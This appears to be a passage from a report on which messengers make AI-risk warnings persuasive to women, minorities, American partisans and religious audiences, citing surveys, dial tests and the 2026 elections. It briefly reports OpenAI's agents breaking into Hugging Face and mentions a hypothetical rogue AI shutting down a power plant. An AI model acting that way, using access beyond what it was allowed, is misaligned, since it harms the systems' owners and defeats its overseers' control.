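Some people think the problem lies in visible traits such as race and gender, rather than in values. In an online discussion of public attitudes to AI, a participant suggested that nerdy white men may do most of the talking about AI risk, leading other people to conclude that nobody like them is worried. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a crowd consistent with this at a March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where the attendees were mostly men and nearly all white, though this was only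 one protest with at most a couple of hundred people.

A survey researcher replied that the evidence seems to show the opposite. In several surveys, women were more likely than men to support pausing AI, to support regulating it, and to expect harm from it. Stone (2026) found the same pattern in Britain in *The UK AI Compass*, a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults. In that survey, 25% of men but only 13% of women were excited about future advances in AI, and women were 10 points more likely to be concerned.

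This is a good reply to the claim that women ignore warnings from men, but a weak one to the claim that women would worry even more if women delivered the warnings. *Religious values and confidence in science* notes that women have generally perceived more risk than men in research and new technologies, so they may start out more concerned whoever is speaking. In an invented example, 60% of men are concerned whoever delivers the warning, while 75% of women are concerned if a woman delivers it and 70% if a man does. Women are more concerned than men in either case, but a male speaker still reduces concern among women by 5 points.

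Differences in attitudes between ethnic groups prove little about the effect of messengers. In Stone's survey, 30% of Black, Asian and other ethnic minority respondents were excited about AI, compared with 17% of white British respondents, and somewhat fewer wanted strong regulation (79% against 86%). Experience with AI could explain the difference, since 80% of the minority respondents had used AI tools, compared with 57% of the white British ones, and in the whole sample people who had used AI were nearly three times as likely to be excited about it. Yet the same figures could be cited as evidence that white messengers put minorities off, just as the survey researcher cited the figures on women.

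Americans who disagree with the 2023 CAIS statement on the risk of extinction from AI don't cite the messenger as a reason, at least when asked to explain why they disagree. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed their comments. The most common reason, in 36% of comments, was that other problems matter more. About 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not a threat yet. No theme concerned anyone's age, sex or race. The theme closest to a criticism of the messengers, in 3% of comments, was that the fear comes from science fiction. One of these commenters thought "these people" watch too many films.

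Rethink Priorities showed these respondents a one-sentence statement that mentions no author, so they had little reason to complain about who was speaking. People may also be unaware that a speaker's appearance affected them, or reluctant to admit it. Still, the comments suggest that a campaign has many ordinary objections to answer before it worries about its speakers' demographics.

Stereotypes of scientists may also affect how the public sees AI researchers. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that film and television usually show scientists as white men, sometimes with mixed motives, and that Americans struggle to name a living scientist. A white male researcher who warns about AI therefore fits the stereotype, which might make him more credible as an expert but less relatable. A black woman with the same job might be more relatable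 but less credible, or she might be both more relatable and more credible.

The survey researcher agreed that an experiment on this would be interesting and thought it would be fairly easy to run. Men and women would each need to hear the same warning from either a man or a woman. If the female speaker raised concern equally among men and women, she would be the better messenger for both groups. The experiment would support demographic matching only if she had more effect on women than on men.

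### "Those people up there"

Stone also held five philanthropically funded focus groups around the UK. When participants used the word "us" about AI, they were mostly talking about money and power. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Mira, asked who would benefit, answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." In the survey, 68% said AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", and 10% chose working people and the middle class.

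Stone writes that every group produced this idea unprompted, although Mira was answering a direct question about who gains. The survey question also offered only those two groups and "not sure", so anyone who expected both to benefit could not say so. Still, the focus groups show people drawing the line between "us" and "them" in their own words, which the American polls do not. They drew it between ordinary people and the rich, and none of the quotations is about scientists as such.

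A researcher could end up on either side of that line. If he talks about jobs that his audience may lose and profits that they won't share, he may sound like one of them. If they learn that he earns a very large salary at an AI company, they will place him with the people up there, even if he agrees with everything they have said. Resigning may not be enough to change their minds. Nita, a civil servant in central government, complained that the bodies advising on AI policy were full of people from the leading labs, former lab employees, and think tanks that the labs fund. She put the former employees on the industry's side, which suggests that others may put Coxon there too. But she works close to AI policy, and people who don't may see more difference between former and current employees.

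A speaker's vocabulary could also mark them as an outsider. Stone found that politicians and other elites talk about AI as a journey, a race or a war, while members of the public more often compare it to brains, machines, monsters and fakes. The journey metaphor, the most common among elites, accounted for 2.3% of the public's descriptions. Many AI warnings are about a "race" between companies or countries, so a researcher who gives one may unintentionally sound like a politician.

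Some members of the public are closer to the alarmed researchers' view of the danger than other technical people are. Deepak, a senior engineer at a technology firm, told Stone that AI was "statistical pattern matching" and that the word "intelligence" was marketing. Rashid, a retired man from the Midlands, compared AI to a god that could destroy all of society. Coxon would agree with Rashid rather than Deepak about extinction.

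## Which messengers American partisans treat as their own

Politicians in both American parties now talk about AI as an issue that sets ordinary people against the rich, much as Stone's British focus groups did, and each party tries to show that the other sides with the billionaires. Partisans could see an ML researcher who warns about AI as belonging to either group.

### Three chief executives and a break-in

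In a dial test, focus group members listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect".

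Musk's support for Republicans makes it harder to conclude that conservatives rejected the executives as outsiders. He put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, about half of it to support Republicans in Texas, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). If shared politics makes a warning credible, his name should have helped with conservatives and hurt with liberals. But participants heard all three names together, so Musk's may have made the warning more credible to conservatives while the other two made it less credible. Engagious doesn't explain why conservatives were unconvinced. They may have suspected a sales pitch, or found the claim far-fetched whoever made it.

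The two rounds also can't establish whether a real event persuades people better than a famous name, because Engagious changed several things at once. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Its writers knew what hadn't worked in July, so the second script would probably have done better even without Hugging Face. There had also been two more weeks of news about AI by the August round.

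The groups were presumably small, as focus groups are, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their scores. If ten conservative men took part in each round and their ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, the difference between the rounds would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so a fairly large improvement could be due to chance. People in a focus group also hear each other talk, so ten participants provide less information than ten separate interviews.

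A proper test would randomly assign a few hundred conservatives and a few hundred liberals to one of four scripts: one that includes the executives, one that includes the break-in, one that includes both, and one that includes neither. If the executives put conservatives off, the script with both should do worse among them than the script with only the break-in.

The groups' views on policy may matter more to a campaign. In the first round, participants supported six proposals, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to keep developing AI, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. So a speaker who can't convince conservatives that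 AI might kill everyone may still win their support for many of the policies that people who give that warning want.

### Quotations without names

The Institute for Family Studies appears to have compared messengers directly. It surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for a study published in January 2026, using a national sample and larger samples in five Republican states and Michigan. Sixty percent agreed with the statement by Pope Leo XIV, and 44% with the one by the Republican senator Josh Hawley. Fewer agreed with statements by Altman (38%), David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser (35%), and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (32%), who called developing AI a moral obligation.

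The Institute for Family Studies removed the names before showing respondents the quotations, so the figures measure only the appeal of the words. Its summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, names the Pope, Hawley and Andreessen but doesn't mention that the quotations were anonymous.

Hawley's quotation would be a good text for a messenger experiment because a reader could easily take it for a speech by the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Hawley said that AI works against "the working man" and is installing "a rich and powerful elite". The institute could show the quotation again and tell a random half of respondents who said it. If seeing his name makes Republicans agree more and Democrats agree less, Hawley's identity matters. If the name changes neither party's agreement much, people are responding to what he said.

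The same survey contained an experiment that did use party labels. Each respondent learned that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

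Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable. Their views on federal preemption, a national law that stops states from regulating AI, depended on where they lived. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, voters from both camps turned against Republican candidates who supported it. Republican voters in Democratic states favoured such candidates.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the quotations, though the institute advises caution about people's predictions of their own votes. The institute had also campaigned publicly against preemption. The bigger limitation is that the experiment measures how a position on AI changes opinions of a candidate. A campaign choosing a speaker needs to know how that person would change opinions about AI.

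None of the three positions concerned extinction, but another question described something close to loss of control. About 69% of voters wanted major fines or penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, nearly the same as the 70% who wanted them if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support in the five Republican states tended to be above the national average. Republicans there apparently need little persuading, from any messenger, that a company should be penalized if it loses control of its system.

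### A politician with no party

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked why AI had not divided voters as immigration and trade had. They ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. About 3,300 of them read no statement. The rest read a statement, attributed to a fictitious politician, that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation.

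The experiment used a political source, but it can't show how partisans treat their own side. The researchers invented the politician so that nobody would mistake the statement for a real leader's speech. The politician was the same in all three statements, which differed in what the politician said and promised. Nobody read the same text without a politician attached, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing from a politician from the effect of the argument.

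The table shows the changes in percentage points compared with people who read nothing.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | -2.6 | -2.9 | -3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | -3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise, which would count against having politicians deliver AI warnings. But this doesn't follow for the pessimistic statement, the one that resembles a warning. It raised demand for intervention the most and had no significant effect on petitions. The drop in willingness to sign came from the other two statements. Willingness also overstates how many people act, since about 43% of the sample said they would sign and only around 3% did.

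The researchers also found that the statements reduced polarisation, which they measured by how many people chose the optimistic or the pessimistic petition instead of a balanced one, not by the distance between parties. They found no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing respondents' reactions to the statements, which is about what one would expect when nobody can tell which side the speaker is on. A Republican who reads that AI will destroy jobs may react quite differently once he learns that the politician who said it is a Democrat.

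When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. The political situation they set out to explain has also changed. Their paper, dated March 2026, describes AI as a subject that parties in Europe and America barely mention, but by that autumn Democrats were running campaign advertisements about it.

### Who gets to speak for conservatives

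Conservatives who warn about AI have to show that worrying about it is conservative, and they have opponents in their own party. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Steve Bannon calls AI "the central issue of our time" and asks whether the "tech bros" or the American people will decide the country's direction. In this framing, a conservative who fears AI is defending his own side, the people, against a few rich men. The article's writer, who runs the technology at an AI company, tells readers that a complaint Bannon likes to make, that data centres are draining the country's water, is essentially fake. A Blaze reader therefore gets the warning and part of the rebuttal from people on the same side.

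Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, argued at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025 that all development of superintelligence should be shut down. About 1,200 people had registered, including many who worked for the Trump administration. He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He put human extinction first among the dangers, but he had noticed that many listeners find it too speculative or distant. He therefore spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion even if everybody survived. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate, and described most American AI developers as liberal atheists from the San Francisco Bay Area.

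In Turner's terms, Miller chose comparisons that placed him and his audience close together and the developers far from both. He thought the talk went well, citing good questions and interest from conservative media. That is weak evidence, since nobody polled the audience before and after, and people who disagreed may have kept quiet.

His approach also makes things harder for other messengers. A listener who accepts that AI developers are godless Californians has a reason to distrust the next ML researcher who warns her, particularly one from San Francisco. Coxon could hardly have given that talk. A liberal who came across his lines about immigration online might well decide that fear of AI belongs to the other side.

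A column in Blaze Media (2026) describes an image President Trump posted of himself above the words "Americanism, Not Effective Altruism!" With this slogan, Trump set the people who warn about AI against America, whereas Bannon had done this to the people who build it. Opponents can use the slogan against anyone warning about AI whom they can connect with effective altruism, whatever that person's politics.

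The column also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told anyone "building Frankenstein" to stop. Taken by itself, this is close to what Miller wants. The columnist, James Poulos, treats it as a rebuke to the "doomers", meaning people who want to create a dangerous machine god and then ask for the power to save the world from it. He groups the builders with the warners, and there is some basis for this, since Amodei and many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are both, as Coxon was until September.

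An ML researcher addressing conservatives has to expect this classification, and resigning from a lab only partly counters it. A researcher who never worked for one of these companies is in a better position. Vance's remark could also help her, because she can agree with a Republican vice president that people shouldn't build something they can't control, then explain why she thinks some companies are doing so. She would be taking Vance's words further than Poulos does, and perhaps further than Vance meant.

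Trump has an advantage over all of them because he leads the party. His endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccine seems to have made Republicans more willing to get it, but on AI his influence works against the warnings. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment suggests that arguments still persuade people whose leader disagrees, so Bannon and Miller could win Republicans over. But it didn't test a dispute in which several prominent party members contradict their leader. Republicans can now find a prominent Republican who holds almost any view of AI, so they can't decide whom to follow by party alone, and they may choose someone who already agrees with them.

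### Who carries warnings to Democrats

Democratic politicians mostly talk about AI as something billionaires are doing to everyone else. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns used paid advertising about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Many advertisements linked a Republican to Trump's rich donors or to subsidies for data centres. Some candidates warned about the dangers of AI, but most of this advertising isn't an AI warning in the sense used here, because harms such as higher electricity bills are not catastrophes.

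In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own creations could cause extinction. Even if Altman and Amodei are poor messengers for a Democratic crowd, Ossoff can use their warning by repeating it as an accusation against them. Liberals in the first dial test found the executives fairly convincing even without a Democrat passing the warning on. A further test could show whether hearing it from a Democrat convinces them more, or whether the attack on the executives makes them doubt the danger too.

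Two other Democratic messengers, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, were behind major state AI laws, and both won seats in Congress. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that Congress must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). He listed lives last, after two concerns that Democratic voters already associate with their party.

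Unions look like promising messengers for working-class Democrats, for the same reasons the electrician persuaded his colleagues, but the evidence so far concerns union members as an audience. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on campaigns in Michigan, heard younger members there worry about the careers they were just starting. A union official could speak about that worry with authority, but if she went on to talk about extinction, members might wonder why she had left her own subject. Civil-rights groups have a similar problem. They have warned for years that software can discriminate in hiring and policing, so many Democrats find them credible on AI, but mainly about harms of that kind. There is no good evidence that hearing a warning about catastrophe from either kind of group changes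 a Democrat's mind.

Tech Oversight thinks the advertisements themselves are evidence that the message works, because campaigns poll and test a message before spending heavily on it, so 130 or more of them must have found this one effective. The argument has some force, since campaigns don't like wasting money. But Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to continue, and it doesn't publish the tests. Consultants also copy each other, and a test that shows an advertisement hurting a Republican doesn't show that viewers became more worried about AI, or that they believed the speaker because he was a Democrat.

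### Opinion before the midterms

Democrats and Republicans were not far apart on the danger of AI at the end of 2025. In a December poll described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI will threaten the future of humanity, and both parties supported strict regulation about equally. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports an Annenberg survey of 1,330 adult citizens in which two-thirds said the government had done too little about AI, with almost no difference by party. The partisan gap on most other issues was between 65 and 76 points.

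The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in the 2024 Axios Harris poll. Two years later, Republicans had become more positive and Democrats had almost nothing favourable to say. The change came under a president who had embraced the industry, which probably explains part of it. If an ML researcher works at one of these companies, the employer's name may now put off Democrats more than Republicans.

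Beliefs about AI's economic effects also follow party lines to some degree. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues sorted about 6,000 Americans and Canadians into four groups by what they expected AI to do to jobs, prices and product quality. These groups matched existing political preferences. Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily turn such differences into a party dispute. *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes cooperation between the parties on AI becoming harder below the national level of government.

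These results are compatible if people agree that the government should do more but disagree about whom AI will hurt and which companies to blame. If so, a messenger who talks only about the danger and the need for rules would meet less partisan resistance than one who attacks or praises the industry. This is a guess based on separate surveys, none of which varied the messenger.

### Whether the 2026 elections sorted AI by party

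Democrats did very well in November 2026, and several of the winners had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most self-identified Republicans also opposed one but still voted mainly for Republicans.

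Democrats can win most opponents of local data centres even if most Republican voters also oppose them. Suppose 52 of every 100 voters choose Democrats and 48 choose Republicans, and that 85% of the Democratic voters and 60% of the Republican voters oppose a local data centre. There are then about 73 opponents, of whom 44, or 60%, voted Democratic. Democrats would win that share even if the issue changed nobody's vote. CBS says the opposition "benefited" Democratic candidates, which may be right, but the exit poll shows only that opposing data centres and voting Democratic were correlated.

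Pollsters disagree about how much the subject mattered. CBS found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted by Mills, found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Voters can call many things major factors, but a figure as low as 1% suggests that Buchanan asked for the main reason. CBS News's larger exit-poll analysis (2026) attributes the result mostly to the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump.

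It is also unclear which party voters trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small edge in a September New York Times/Siena poll. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres in a post-election poll for the advocacy group Climate Power. The second poll covered only battleground voters and data centres, and Climate Power had an obvious interest in the result. Opinion may have shifted between the two polls, but they can't establish that it did.

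Local votes on data centres show less partisan division. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 ballot contests. In a discussion reported by Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that voted for restrictions. The contests weren't a national sample. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some were outright bans while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Still, residents can vote on a nearby data centre without having to vote for a party at the same time.

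AI industry money doesn't divide by party either. Leading the Future, a political network whose donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the count. That comparison overstates Leading the Future's success, because the network backed many candidates in safe seats. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A national swing against the party explains this better than voters' views on AI policy, which should have produced different results for the two networks'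 Republicans.

The best-known election contest involving AI was a Democratic primary. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost after Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats who wanted that message could choose between two candidates from their own party.

Some politicians now hold positions you wouldn't expect from their party's slogans. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, has concerns about AI but stresses the need to preserve American innovation. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican backed by Public First, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican, who then endorsed the kind of state regulation its donors oppose and won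 the governorship. A Florida conservative arguing in favour of AI regulation can now cite a fellow Republican, the governor-elect.

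## Which messengers religious audiences treat as their own

Religious people don't form a single group. Many of the voters whom Bannon and Miller want to reach go to church, but they may not all regard a pastor or a pope who warns them about AI as one of their own. A listener can think of herself as a member of her congregation, as a Baptist, as a Christian or as a believer of any kind. A speaker who shares the broadest of these identities with her may still be an outsider to the narrower ones.

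### Two Baptist pastors

Joseph Hutchinson, 74, preaches to about 150 people at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. In the autumn of 2026, he gave a sermon linking AI to the Book of Revelation and warned them, "AI wants to be God." He told Tim Higgins of the Wall Street Journal that in about 50 years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

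Adolphus Lacey leads Bethany Baptist Church in Brooklyn. In *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter*, Lacey (2026) urged other faith leaders to start using AI now, because big changes often leave underserved communities behind. He writes his sermons by hand, then asks ChatGPT where someone new to the faith might get lost.

Both men are Baptists, but Lacey writes for Black churches that worry about exclusion, while Hutchinson speaks to people who read the news alongside biblical prophecy. Hutchinson's alarm about AI would appeal to campaigners, but he agrees with President Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead, so his politics may matter more than his alarm on questions of policy.

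Hutchinson's theology creates another difficulty for AI warnings, which usually assume that listeners will want to prevent the catastrophe. He expects the rapture, when Christ will take believers up to heaven, and says that what is coming "doesn't scare me", though it bothers him for people who aren't ready. Someone who thinks the Bible foretold the catastrophe may prepare her soul instead of writing to her senator, although she could do both. Hutchinson also said that when other people predict doom, his listeners conclude that "the preacher must have been right", so warnings from outsiders make him more credible in his church.

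A religious messenger's reach also depends on the audience's point of comparison. A Baptist in Orangeburg will probably see Pope Leo XIV as a Catholic when comparing him with Hutchinson, but may see him as a fellow Christian when comparing him with a technology executive who hopes to defeat death. A rabbi might also benefit from comparison with the executive, but he would lose that advantage if the argument relied on the Book of Revelation.

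Nationality can divide people who share a faith. In *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, DeLashmutt (2026) accepted that North Atlantic fears about AI are justified but argued that resistance "can also be a luxury". A Filipino Christian might therefore hear a European bishop's warning as advice from a rich foreigner.

Some religious bodies deliberately address a narrow audience. In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published a statement of principles on AI. When critics complained that its theology was too narrow, the ERLC replied that this was intentional, since it was "not claiming to speak for all evangelicals, much less for all of Christendom". The narrow theology probably made the statement more persuasive to Southern Baptists and less so to everyone else.

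### Dignity, work, worship and catastrophe

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical (a papal letter setting out Church teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI, on 15 May 2026. The Vatican noted in its *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers in the Industrial Revolution. According to Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Leo XIV was the first pope to present an encyclical to a mass audience himself instead of leaving it to a cardinal. So Catholics who heard about it were likely to attribute it to him personally.

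Leo urged humility and warned against seeking transcendence by earthly means. In a passage that Higgins quotes, he described the danger as "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means". That could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted. A Catholic could agree with the whole passage and still think human extinction far-fetched, so supporting this part of Leo's teaching is not the same as believing an AI warning.

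The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) issued a policy statement on AI in the autumn of 2026. On its AI policy page, the NAE starts from Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image, and concludes that the development, deployment and regulation of AI must all uphold human dignity. It wants Congress to protect the most vulnerable. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), NAE president Walter Kim wrote of "transformational opportunities" and said that people must shape AI before it shapes them, but he is not calling for a halt.

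Kim also signed a joint statement in Rome in October 2025. Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists other signatories, including the Israeli writer Micah Goodman and the president of BioLogos, a faith and science organisation that Francis Collins founded. After Leo published his encyclical, religious leaders reaffirmed the statement in Athens. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* gives the statement's five principles as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good.

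The demand that AI stay under human control comes closest to an AI warning. It may mean that a doctor should make the final decision about a patient, or that people must be able to stop a system that resists them. Only the second meaning concerns loss of control in the sense used here.

Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Vatican-backed Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions followed in Hiroshima in 2024. The Rome Call's principles, such as transparency and impartiality, are broad enough for a technology company to accept, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. Interfaith coalitions can also support much stronger demands, as when religious leaders signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence.

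Other church statements deal with more immediate matters. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which Southern Baptist leaders support, advises ministers to pursue wisdom, champion human dignity, promote truth, cultivate trust and protect privacy. Chris Goswami, founder of the AI Christian Partnership in Britain, said in Christian Today's *‘We don’t want to lose the Holy Spirit’* that supporting people whose jobs AI disrupts may be the churches' biggest pastoral task over the next two to five years. A minister who has spoken credibly about jobs or privacy still has to explain why he is now talking about extinction, just as a union official would.

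### Babel, Eden and the talk of building a god

In his encyclical, Leo compared AI to the Tower of Babel, which people in Genesis build to reach the heavens. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel warned of a revived urge "to play God" (Christian Daily International, *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*). People who grew up with these stories can recognize their characters in a developer who says he is building a godlike intelligence. In Turner's terms, the developer's claim has strong normative fit, because it matches what these audiences expect from people who want to do without God.

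When asked whether God exists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered, "Not yet." Russell Moore, an evangelical writer and former head of the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, heard "chilling echoes" of Genesis 3, in which the serpent tells Eve that she can be like God (Moore, 2025, *Moore to the Point*). Kurzweil may have been joking, but a believer who hears the same echoes is unlikely to think of him as one of her own.

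People can also become associated with the same language without ever using it. The Western Journal's *Christians Must Show Why AI Code Can Never Replace God's Creation* groups Altman, Andreessen, Amodei, the investor Peter Thiel and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as people who treat "death as a bug to be patched". The columnist concedes that Amodei writes "in more restrained terms", but includes him for hoping that biology will give people control over ageing. Amodei and Thiel disagree about whether to slow AI down, but a Christian who compares their views on extending life will put them in the same group.

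A researcher who warns of a godlike machine has a similar problem, because he seems to believe that a machine could be a god. Some Christians will find that blasphemous and others silly. In Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, the biophysicist David Watts said that belief in the inevitability of superintelligence is a myth "based upon a materialist worldview". To him, the warning itself shows that the speaker doesn't share his faith. When Hutchinson tells his congregation that AI wants to be God, they know he is condemning it, but the same sentence could sound like a boast from a San Francisco engineer.

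The warning doesn't need this language. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they were conscious, and a listener who is certain that no machine has a soul can still fear one that people can't switch off. John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and defender of Christianity, comes close to this argument in Christian Today's *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox*, where he compares AI to a sharp knife, which can save a life in surgery or take one. But in September 2026 he stressed a different danger to his Christian audience, that AI would make young people stop reading, and so stop reading Scripture.

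People who object to developers' language on religious grounds may still accept their technical authority. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults in May 2024 whose expertise matters for deciding whether an AI system has experiences of its own. Most rated technical AI researchers "very" or "extremely" important, even though many believers would call this a question about souls. Devout people may differ from the average respondent.

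### Russell Moore vouches for people he dislikes

In September 2026 the American evangelical magazine Christianity Today published *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). In its summary, the magazine said that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control, and asked why no one cares.

Moore grants in his headline that the executives seem awful, so an evangelical can go on seeing Altman and Amodei as outsiders and still ask whether they are right. An insider who vouches for outsiders in this way gives the group some reason to trust their claim without presenting them as members.

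Moore's record makes him a good person to do this. In February 2025, his *Tech Broligarchs Want Jesus Out of the Way* attacked the ambitions of "every would-be 'master of the universe'" in technology. That October he interviewed the novelist Paul Kingsnorth about why AI feels more like a presence than a tool (*Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, The Russell Moore Show, 2025). As early as 2019, when he ran the ERLC, WORLD's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI* quoted him saying that the church must be "proactive in understanding AI". His readers have little reason to suspect that he went easy on the executives because he admires them.

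But Moore can't check whether the systems are almost beyond control. He can only tell his readers that the claim deserves a hearing, and they would still depend on the executives for whether it is true. Many conservative evangelicals also no longer consider him one of theirs, because he criticised Trump in 2016 and left the Southern Baptist Convention in 2021. Hutchinson might be a better person to vouch for Amodei in Orangeburg, if he were willing. Nobody has measured whether Moore's article changed what readers believe.

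*The Peril and Promise of AI*, published in the conservative magazine The American Spectator, makes a harsher version of the same argument. Under the heading "Psychopathic Tech Lords", it urges readers to listen to Geoffrey Hinton "ringing the alarm bells" and says that Elon Musk was right to want to put the brakes on AI. Some readers may remember the insult in the heading better than the endorsement of Hinton and Musk.

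Leo gave an outsider a more public welcome when he presented his encyclical with Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, seated beside him. Olah said that his company needs "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". The appearance gave Catholics a reason to listen to Olah, and people in technology could see that an AI developer took Leo seriously. But an insider can't control what a guest's company does later. Higgins mentions a New York Times report that Anthropic had lobbied the Vatican, without success, to change its view on whether AI could be conscious. A Catholic who had accepted Olah as Leo's guest might now see him as a lobbyist.

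Insiders can also decline to endorse a warning. Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about AI companies that become cautious just as their share prices look shaky. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought extinction "seems overblown", although he expected that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. None of the five Christian thinkers quoted in the article endorsed the prediction of extinction. Five people chosen by a journalist are not a representative sample, but their comments show that a campaign that looks for experts who share its audience's faith may find that those experts don't share its fears.

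### The religious case for building AI

Some Christians argue that building AI is a moral duty. Will Manidis, an AI entrepreneur who describes himself as a Christian, told Mother Jones that technology's supporters had failed to "communicate a coherent apologetic" (*Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI*, 2026). Apologetics is the reasoned defence of a faith to outsiders. He thinks that unless someone can explain why innovation is a moral imperative, the public will tax the industry and then loot it.

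The Greek news site Newsbeast, in a summary of the Mother Jones article, names Thiel and Katherine Boyle, an ally of Vice President Vance, as leaders of the effort to persuade Christians. It reports that they and their allies say AI could support the traditional family by letting mothers work from home and giving every child a digital tutor. On the subject of family, a churchgoer may feel closer to an investor than to an unmarried researcher who talks about extinction.

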